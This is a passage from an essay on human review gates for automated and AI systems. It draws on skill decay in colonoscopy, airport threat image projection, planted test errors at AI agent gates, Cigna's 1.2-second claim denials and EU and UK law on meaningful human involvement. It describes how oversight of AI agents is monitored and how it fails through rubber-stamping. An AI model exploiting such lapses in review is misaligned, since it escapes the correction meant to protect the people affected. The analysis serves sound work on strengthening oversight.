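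Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote a commentary on the Polish study, replies in the same article that AI needs long-term human supervision. Developers train a model at one point in time, and its performance can change as the world changes. Doctors who can no longer recognize subtle adenomas can't tell when the software has started missing them. The same argument applies to a review gate, which exists because the machine may be wrong.

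van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, take a position between these two. When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argue, people practise that part less and attend to other things, which becomes unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the abilities it needs when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend "deliberate AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation.

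### Pilots and programmers

Aviation has faced this problem for longer. Rosenbluth notes that pilots receive special training to keep their skills sharp now that planes have autopilot. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

A pilot practises flying by hand because she may have to take the controls. A reviewer more often has to notice that a proposal is wrong, so she should practise judging cases. A developer who writes a little code by hand each week stays in practice at writing code, but at the gate she has to find faults in code she didn't write.

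The recent evidence on programmers concerns skills they never acquired. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* reports that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in January 2026 with programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Of the 52 developers, those who simply adopted the AI's code scored 17 percentage points lower on a comprehension test than those who worked without AI, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. Developers who asked the AI for explanations did better. Novices who used AI freely in Sankaranarayanan's experiment had similar trouble when they had to fix a bug alone.

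Learners like these need unaided work to acquire the skill in the first place, so they probably need much more of it than experts do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts also rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey did not measure their skills.

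### Ten unaided cases in a hundred

Suppose an insurance reviewer decides 100 claims a day with an AI's recommendation, taking two minutes over each, and needs five minutes to decide one alone. Her employer has her decide 10 of them unaided. The extra time is

$$10 \times (5 - 2) = 30 \text{ minutes a day}$$

This lengthens her 200 minutes of reviewing by 15%. Over a month of 20 working days, it adds 10 hours and produces 200 unaided decisions.

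Those decisions are useful as a baseline only if software picks the claims at random. If the reviewer chose them, she would probably pick easy ones, and her unaided accuracy would look higher than it is. Somebody also has to establish the right answers. Suppose a senior colleague checks the 200 unaided decisions and 200 of the aided ones without knowing which are which, and finds that 172 of the unaided decisions (86%) and 184 of the aided ones (92%) are correct.

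The AI seems to add six points, but the margin of error is also about six points, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twelve points. The month-to-month change in her unaided accuracy has a margin of nearly seven points, so a decline as large as the one in Poland could go unnoticed. Pooling ten reviewers with similar results would reduce both margins to about two points.

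The checking takes more time than the unaided work. At five minutes a claim, 400 checks a month take about 33 hours. An employer could check fewer claims and wait longer for an answer, or rely on outcomes that emerge anyway, such as successful appeals, though those reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests.

A month of random cases also includes few of the rare dangerous ones. If one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, the 200 unaided decisions will include about two frauds, too few to estimate her unsafe approval rate.

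The employer should also measure unaided accuracy before introducing the AI. In Poland, the detection rate in aided examinations was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided ones from the same months, though this gap could be due to chance. It was also 3.1 points lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. A centre that started measuring only after the introduction would have seen that the AI appeared to help, but would have missed the decline in unaided detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials of colonoscopy AI may have overstated its benefit in this way, because their doctors had already been exposed to AI when they did the unaided examinations.

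The three purposes call for different arrangements. To restore attention, the ten claims should come in a block when the reviewer is getting tired, perhaps in mid-afternoon. But a baseline measured only when she is tired will understate her ability. Varying the time of the block from day to day reduces that bias. To preserve her skill, she needs practice on difficult and unusual claims. A random sample seldom contains these, so old cases with known answers would be better.

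### Withholding an aid that works

If the AI improves decisions, the people whose cases the reviewer decides without it face a greater risk of a wrong decision so that she can practice. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. If a clinic read one scan in ten the standard way, it would miss or delay finding about one more cancer for every 7,000 women screened. This would be justified only if the practice prevented at least as much harm elsewhere, and nobody has measured that benefit.

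Unaided work is easier to defend in colonoscopy. The Polish centres could alternate between examinations with and without AI because both were part of routine care. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial, found no added benefit from AI among highly experienced doctors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more polyps that are not precancerous, and that no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction in bowel cancer. Unaided work becomes harder to defend as the evidence for an aid gets stronger.

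When reviewers practise without the aid on old cases or in simulation, no patient depends on their answers, and the correct answers are already known. But reviewers may treat a practice case differently from a live one, so practice gives a less reliable baseline than live work.

For live cases, the AI can keep running where the reviewer can't see it, and a second person can look at any case where the AI and the reviewer disagree before the decision takes effect. This would work for a scan or an insurance claim but not during a colonoscopy, because the doctor might have to repeat the examination to find what she missed. The reviewer may also be less careful if she knows the AI is still checking her cases. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

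Similarly, a developer using a coding agent can judge one command in ten without seeing the safety classifier's verdict. The classifier stays on and blocks any command it classifies as destructive, even if she approves it.

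## Planting known errors to test reviewers

A planted error, or canary, is a known fault that someone inserts into the review stream to see whether the reviewer catches it. A month of an insurance reviewer's claims may include only two frauds, too few to show how often she would miss one, so her employer can plant more. The right answer is known in advance, so nobody has to work it out afterwards. Airports routinely test screeners this way with images of weapons.

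### Fake weapons in real bags

Airport screeners search X-rays of baggage for guns, knives and bombs, which hardly ever appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), and many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains how it works. The system picks an X-ray of a weapon from a library, chooses a position and angle, and merges it into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, the system reveals that the weapon was a projection and records a hit or a miss.

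A screener's hit rate is the share of projected weapons she catches. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum rate has to take remedial training and pass a test on reading X-rays before she can return to work. TIP also gives screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at a European airport, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. These figures probably overstate how many real weapons screeners would catch. When 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from the airport, they judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners can catch such images more easily than a well-hidden bomb, and they may learn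 to look for the flaws instead of weapons.

Screeners found 65% of the images unrealistic when the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag, where clutter makes an odd position less noticeable. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often, but not exclusively, because screeners might pay less attention to trays if the weapons appeared only in bags.

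Threat image projection (TIP) scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on TIP also do better on a certification test. But a hit rate doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%.

### Why people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured it with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper lists later studies that found the effect with driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

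*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible causes of the low-prevalence effect. People may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or be less drawn to objects that resemble one. Unlike habituation, the effect doesn't require a repeated stimulus, since every bag a screener checks looks different.

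How often each kind of target appears also affects how well people spot it. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players caught 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer at an AI gate may therefore often catch the agent's usual mistakes but miss one it makes once a year. As the agent improves, a larger share of its mistakes will be rare ones.

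### Whether extra targets help

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's group later tried. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but making people respond more slowly and having two people search together did not.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a weapon, without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a weapon, and told people after each answer in a burst whether they were right. With the bursts, people missed no larger a share of the rare weapons than of the frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with weapons from those without (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made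 them more willing to report a weapon.

Professionals seem to gain more. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested American screeners on five sets of bags, with weapons rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set and kept some of that advantage on the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Practice may explain part of the advantage on the fifth set, since it came last. Chen and Howe note that d′ rose in this study and in a similar one with specialists who screen for cervical cancer, but that the effect of a burst of frequent targets fades within a few dozen images.

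Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets instead, which is closer to TIP. Students looked for a T among similar shapes, and 10% of ordinary trials contained one. Adding 50 planted Ts with feedback to 250 ordinary trials raised the share of ordinary Ts that students found and left false alarms below 2.2%. Scattering the planted Ts worked about as well as showing them in a burst. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, likewise advises that short, spaced bursts work as well as random insertion.

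In a later experiment, the students searched for both Ts and Os. The plants helped them find each letter in proportion to how many plants matched that letter. Eye tracking suggested that plants drew attention to similar shapes but didn't lead people to inspect more of the display. If an employer plants only payments to the wrong recipient, reviewers may get better at checking recipients but not at noticing raw invoice rows in an attachment.

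Chen and Howe's own results were less encouraging. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader could do better with the same amount of work if many targets were planted. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about five plants for every seven ordinary images. In their experiment, which used blurred discs as simulated tumours, single readers with plants caught more targets than double reading did but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, measured by d′, was about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. With only 14 initial readers, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also did not compare single readers with and without plants.

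The benefit is hard to copy because these experiments used so many plants. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, one trial in six was a plant. At that rate, a gate that receives 1,000 real requests would need 200 fake ones added. One plant in every hundred requests can measure a reviewer's performance over time, but it probably won't make her much more alert.

### Planting a fault at an AI gate

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes this kind of test for banks, called "habituation testing". The bank periodically inserts wrong proposals among the agent's own, blocks them before they can take effect, and measures how many the reviewers catch.

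At the invoice gate, the test could start from a real request to send the auditor a correct report.csv. Software copies the request, replaces the totals in the copy's attachment with invented invoice rows, and shows the reviewer the copy. The program that carries out approved actions checks each one against a list of planted requests hidden from the reviewer and the agent, and refuses to send the copy even if she approves it. If that block fails, the auditor receives only invented data. The real request waits for its own review, because her decision on the copy doesn't show whether the original should be sent.

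Real agent mistakes that reviewers or auditors later found are probably the best source of planted errors. They look authentic, and somebody has already established what was wrong. The collection should include rare kinds of mistake as well as common ones, because practice with common ones may not help reviewers catch the rare ones. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which showing a water bottle on 44% of trials did not help people find a rare gun.

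The employer also needs to plant some harmless requests that look suspicious, such as one involving a file called invoices_raw.csv that contains only totals. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error but wrongly reject these requests. Her decisions on both kinds of planted request give an unsafe approval rate and a legitimate approval rate. The legitimate approval rate will be lower than for ordinary requests because the planted harmless requests are deliberately hard.

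The gate should reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer answers. If she rejected it, she needs to know it was planted so that she doesn't report an incident that never happened. If she approved it, the gate can show her what she missed, for example by displaying the invoice rows beside the user's instruction to send only totals.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed plants could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. A single miss justifies little more than a break, because good reviewers miss some too. Someone who catches 88% of plants, like the average screener at the airport above, has a 92% chance of missing at least one of twenty. After a miss, a colleague could also recheck what the reviewer approved in the previous hour, since the same lapse may have let through a real error. A low score over many plants is a better reason for retraining, or for pausing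 the reviewer's approvals and sending the queue to someone else.

Hsu and colleagues sort a bank's agent deployments into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person has to approve every material action. If the approval logs show that people are approving by reflex, the deployment moves to the next tier, where the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it needs it. The bank can then no longer claim that a person checks each action.

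Neither of these papers reports a trial, and nobody seems to have published how often reviewers catch planted errors at a live AI gate. The closest result is from Anthropic's experiment with a swapped command, but each tester saw only one swap, and in a study rather than at work. The evidence from baggage and medical images may also transfer poorly to agents' plans, where a fault may be a missing step rather than something with a recognisable shape, such as a gun.

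### How many plants a score needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%. One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is Wilson's formula:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p$ = 0.75, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the interval for the reviewer's true catch rate runs from 53% to 89%. Even if she caught all 20 planted errors, the interval would extend down to 84%.

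Now suppose the employer wants to know whether her catch rate has fallen from 75% to 50% between two periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the number of plants needed in each period is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 58$$

where *p*₁ is 0.75, *p*₂ is 0.50 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.625. That is 116 plants in all. With only 20 in each period, the employer would detect the drop a little over a third of the time. If 75% is instead a fixed standard that she has to meet, so that nobody has to estimate her earlier rate, about 30 plants are enough.

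At one planted error a day, it takes nearly three months to reach 58, so a reviewer could work at the lower level for a whole quarter before there were enough results to detect it. At five a day, it takes 12 working days. If she spends about half a minute on each, as with the requests in the ledger study, five add less than three minutes to her day. Preparing 100 believable errors a month is much more work, but ten reviewers could share the same set if they didn't warn each other about it. Pooling their results at one planted error each per day would produce 58 in six days, but would only reveal a decline in the group, not who was responsible.

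### Signals that need no planting

A gate's logs also contain indirect signs of how carefully people review. Hsu et al. and Mitchell et al. both propose tracking review time and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Hsu et al. add the edit rate, and Mitchell et al. add whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. Each of these measures can fall for reasons other than carelessness, and a careless reviewer can still keep it high.

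| Signal | Possible warning | Innocent explanation | How it can look healthy without careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Gets shorter, or stays the same for more complex requests | She has become quicker at a familiar task | She leaves the prompt open while she answers email |
| Edit rate | Falls | The agent's drafts have improved | She changes the greeting and ignores the attachment |
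| Rejection rate | Falls | The agent makes fewer mistakes | She rejects requests at random |
| Requests for more evidence | Stay rare when the stakes are high | The screen already shows what she needs | She opens the file but doesn't read it |

Review time is most informative when compared across requests of different difficulty. A reviewer who spends four seconds on a calendar entry may be doing her job, but if she also spends four seconds on a forty-page contract, she can't have read it.

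These signals take almost no effort to collect, and they cover every request. An employer could use them to decide when to plant more errors. For instance, if the time a reviewer spends on each request halves over a month, planting 30 errors in the following weeks would help show whether she has become efficient or careless.

### Learning the test

Reviewers may learn to recognise the plants, as some airport screeners do. At an AI gate, the giveaway might be an invented supplier that appears nowhere else in the accounts, or wording unlike the agent's. The employer could have experienced reviewers rate how realistic the plants look, as Riz à Porta and colleagues did with projected weapons. Using each plant only briefly limits what reviewers can remember or pass on. CREST warns that unrealistic plants can make the search harder by giving people an additional kind of target to look for.

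Planted errors are harder to game than review time, because a reviewer has to find the error to score well. But an employer can still game them by planting obvious errors. A bank would have a reason to do this if it would lose its claim to human approval when reviewers missed too many. Hsu and colleagues' highest level of assurance requires an independent assessor to run the tests, which would help most if the assessor also chose the errors.

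The programme probably doesn't need to be kept secret from reviewers, as long as they don't know which requests are tests. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets and their purpose, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, and the plants still made people more willing to report a target.

Telling reviewers about the tests doesn't answer the objection that testing them is workplace surveillance. Airports openly use individual scores to decide who needs retraining, which is easier to justify when a miss could let a bomb onto an aircraft. In an office, reporting only team results would protect individuals, but it would also hide a reviewer who has stopped reading. A compromise is to use individual scores to decide who needs breaks or training, but not to set pay or dismiss anyone. If a reviewer's pay depends on her catch rate, she has good reason to reject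 anything that looks like a test, including genuine requests that people are waiting for.

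## Sign-off in bulk and what the law counts as real review

Planted errors can reveal that reviewers have stopped reading, but an employer that saves money with each approval has little reason to plant any. The best-known review gate with this incentive is at the American health insurer Cigna.

In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published figures from internal Cigna documents. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

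Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares claims with a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify them. If a claim doesn't match, the software proposes a denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds, so this doctor's signature is the review gate. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former employee, a doctor, said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

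One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An external reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

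This defence has some merit, because if a plan doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, comparing two codes may be enough to settle the claim. Nobody has published what share of the 300,000 denials was wrong. But a rule that matches codes can be wrong about a particular patient, as it was about van Terheyden, and the doctor's sign-off was supposed to catch such errors.

### Why a better screen would not have helped

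People read roughly four words a second, so they can read about five in 1.2 seconds. That is too little time to review a patient's history, however well the display is organised.

Cigna ran the gate in a way that kept reviews short. Every month, medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about 3,000 per working day. ProPublica doesn't report whether the scores affected anyone's pay, but a doctor who opened every file would have immediately stood out as slow.

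The savings also depended on the review costing almost nothing. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, when it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews of those claims would have cost more than the denials saved. A company planning any gate can do the same calculation. If automation saves money only when people don't examine its output, managers will be under constant pressure to shorten the review.

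Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so a doctor who signed a wrong one would usually not learn of the mistake.

### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients said Cigna's insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that the plan's plain language ruled this out, even if the court gave Cigna's interpretation the greatest deference.

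He also allowed a claim based on a California law that lets only licensed, competent health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the 1.2-second figure is correct. Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna had presented evidence that PxDx never handled their cases and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

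By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026, to request class-action status. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### How many cases fit into an hour

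The time a reviewer spends on each case determines how many she can handle:

$$\text{cases per hour} = \frac{3600}{\text{seconds per case}}$$

| Time per case | Cases per hour | Hours needed for 300,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3,000 | 100 |
| 33 seconds | 109 | 2,750 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 25,000 |

People using the consent ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested typically took about 33 seconds, and they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. If reviewing a claim takes five minutes, Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors working full time for those two months. At 1.2 seconds per claim, one doctor could have reviewed them all in two and a half weeks.

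An employer should therefore decide how long a case needs before deciding how many to send. It can measure this by planting errors and timing how long careful reviewers take to catch a typical one. Suppose a case needs five minutes and a reviewer can spend four hours a day on reviews, which is enough for 48 cases. If the agent produces 200 a day, the employer can hire four more reviewers, send only the 48 riskiest cases to the gate, or make the agent wait. If it does none of these, the volume alone will cut the reviewer's time to 72 seconds per case.

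The daily limit should also leave some slack, because requests arrive in bunches. Under a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, a reviewer who averages 33 seconds per case clears a request about 1.1 minutes after it arrives if she is busy half the time, and about 5.5 minutes after if she is busy 90% of the time. People waiting for approvals will start to complain long before she reaches her theoretical maximum, and the easiest way for her to satisfy them is to click faster.

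### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies have recently run into this limit. Programmers usually propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

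By April 2026, the company had nearly reached the target. Developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
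| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and nearly everything beyond it was approved with a click or got no human attention. The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests had tripled. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

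Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and they may have had less to say once an AI reviewer had already commented. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers didn't open a bug fix more often than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that the measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

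Reviewers also weren't more careless with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Review thinned across the whole queue, as we would expect if the cause was workload rather than too much trust in AI.

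Evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code at 224 organisations. Pull requests with signs of AI authorship typically had a human review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors the paper classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The gap may therefore come more from a small number of prolific contributors than from AI-written code in general.

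Low-effort submissions add to the burden of volume. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. AI reviewers don't necessarily make the work manageable. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up than other developers did. The same study quotes instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human code review altogether. That policy is risky, but it does prevent one-click approvals from being mistaken for review.

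### What European law requires of a gate

Some companies can't openly drop human review because the law restricts fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision and decisions that another law authorises. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies have a reason to add a person who does nothing.

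The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, requires oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp profiles that software generated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

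In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A review gate therefore doesn't make a decision human if the clerk nearly always follows the score.

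The court did not say how strongly a bank can rely on the scores before it relies on them too strongly. A high rate of agreement with the scores can't settle the question, because the scores may be right. Pre-commitment would give the bank better evidence of how much it relies on them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

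Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires that the system enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on its output. But awareness is a weak remedy. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard about security incidents were less careful than the rest. The Act sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time per case. Most permission prompts in coding agents fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

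### The British test

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can specify by regulation which cases qualify. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on February 5, 2026, and moved British law from a general ban with exceptions to general permission with safeguards. People affected by an automated decision must be able to learn about it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

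*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement. UK law doesn't govern Cigna's American claims, but applying the criteria to PxDx as its critics describe it shows which are hard to satisfy.

| A reviewer should | PxDx, as ProPublica and the plaintiffs describe it |
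|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | The signature came before the denial, but no real review took place |
| Be able to influence the outcome | On paper |
| Have the discretion and authority to alter it | On paper |
| Have suitable training and understand the system's limits | The reviewers were doctors; how well they understood the software is unclear |
| Take the relevant data into account | No, because they did not open patient files |

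A company could document most of these with job descriptions and training certificates. Only the last takes time on every case, and the ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria to every decision, so checking a sample isn't enough. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved. But the draft gives no figure for how long a review should take or how many cases one person may handle, and a log of signatures could pass for a record of involvement. In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

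The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so an approval button would pass even if reviewers clicked it without thinking.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of the policies expect of them. Experiments show that people defer to bad advice, override good advice and seldom notice when they are doing either. Green concludes that the policies legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That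 person then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

One reply is that even an empty oversight requirement gives people something to enforce. The patients in California could sue partly because Cigna had promised that a doctor would decide and state law required a licensed professional. Had the law allowed the software to deny claims alone, the 1.2 seconds would have been no grounds for complaint. So the rule was useful after the gate had failed. But reporters had to obtain internal documents before the patients could sue, and the case is still unresolved more than three years later.

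Another reply is that Green's evidence concerns ordinary gates, and that some designs work better. The consent ledger and the cognitive forcing in the meal experiment both reduced the number of errors people accepted, though people still accepted many. These results support requiring better gates more than trusting gates in general.

For many decisions, British law now allows organisations to replace human review with a right to appeal to a human. That would be more honest than pretending to review each decision, but it only helps people who appeal. If Cigna was right to expect 5% of patients to appeal, no one would examine the denials of the other 95%.

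These replies do not weaken Green's demand for evidence either. None of Article 22, Article 14 or the ICO's list requires an organisation to measure how many bad proposals its reviewers approve. A regulator could ask for the unsafe approval rate on planted errors, the legitimate approval rate and the number of cases each reviewer handles per day. Someone independent of the agency would have to choose the errors.

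### When a second reviewer adds something

The AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

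Hospitals have long used a similar rule for medication. In an independent double-check, a second nurse calculates the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shows her the syringe and says something like "five milligrams, right?" The second nurse starts from an answer, like a reviewer who sees the machine's recommendation first.

In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses. When hospital policy required a double-check, nurses nearly always did one, but it was rarely independent. The required checks had no statistically reliable link to fewer errors. When nurses chose to do a check that policy didn't require, errors were less common. Nurses may have been more attentive when they had a reason to ask for help, though more careful nurses may also ask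 more often. Each check took about 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

A second person can help under better conditions. In a 2018 simulation with planted errors, Douglass and colleagues randomised nurses to check medication alone or in pairs. Pairs caught a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for nurses alone, and a wrong vial 100% of the time, compared with 54%. These gaps are very uncertain because the trial had only 43 pairs. It also compared one nurse with two, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on the two nurses checking independently.

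A simple calculation suggests that it matters a great deal. If each reviewer catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^2 = 84\%$$

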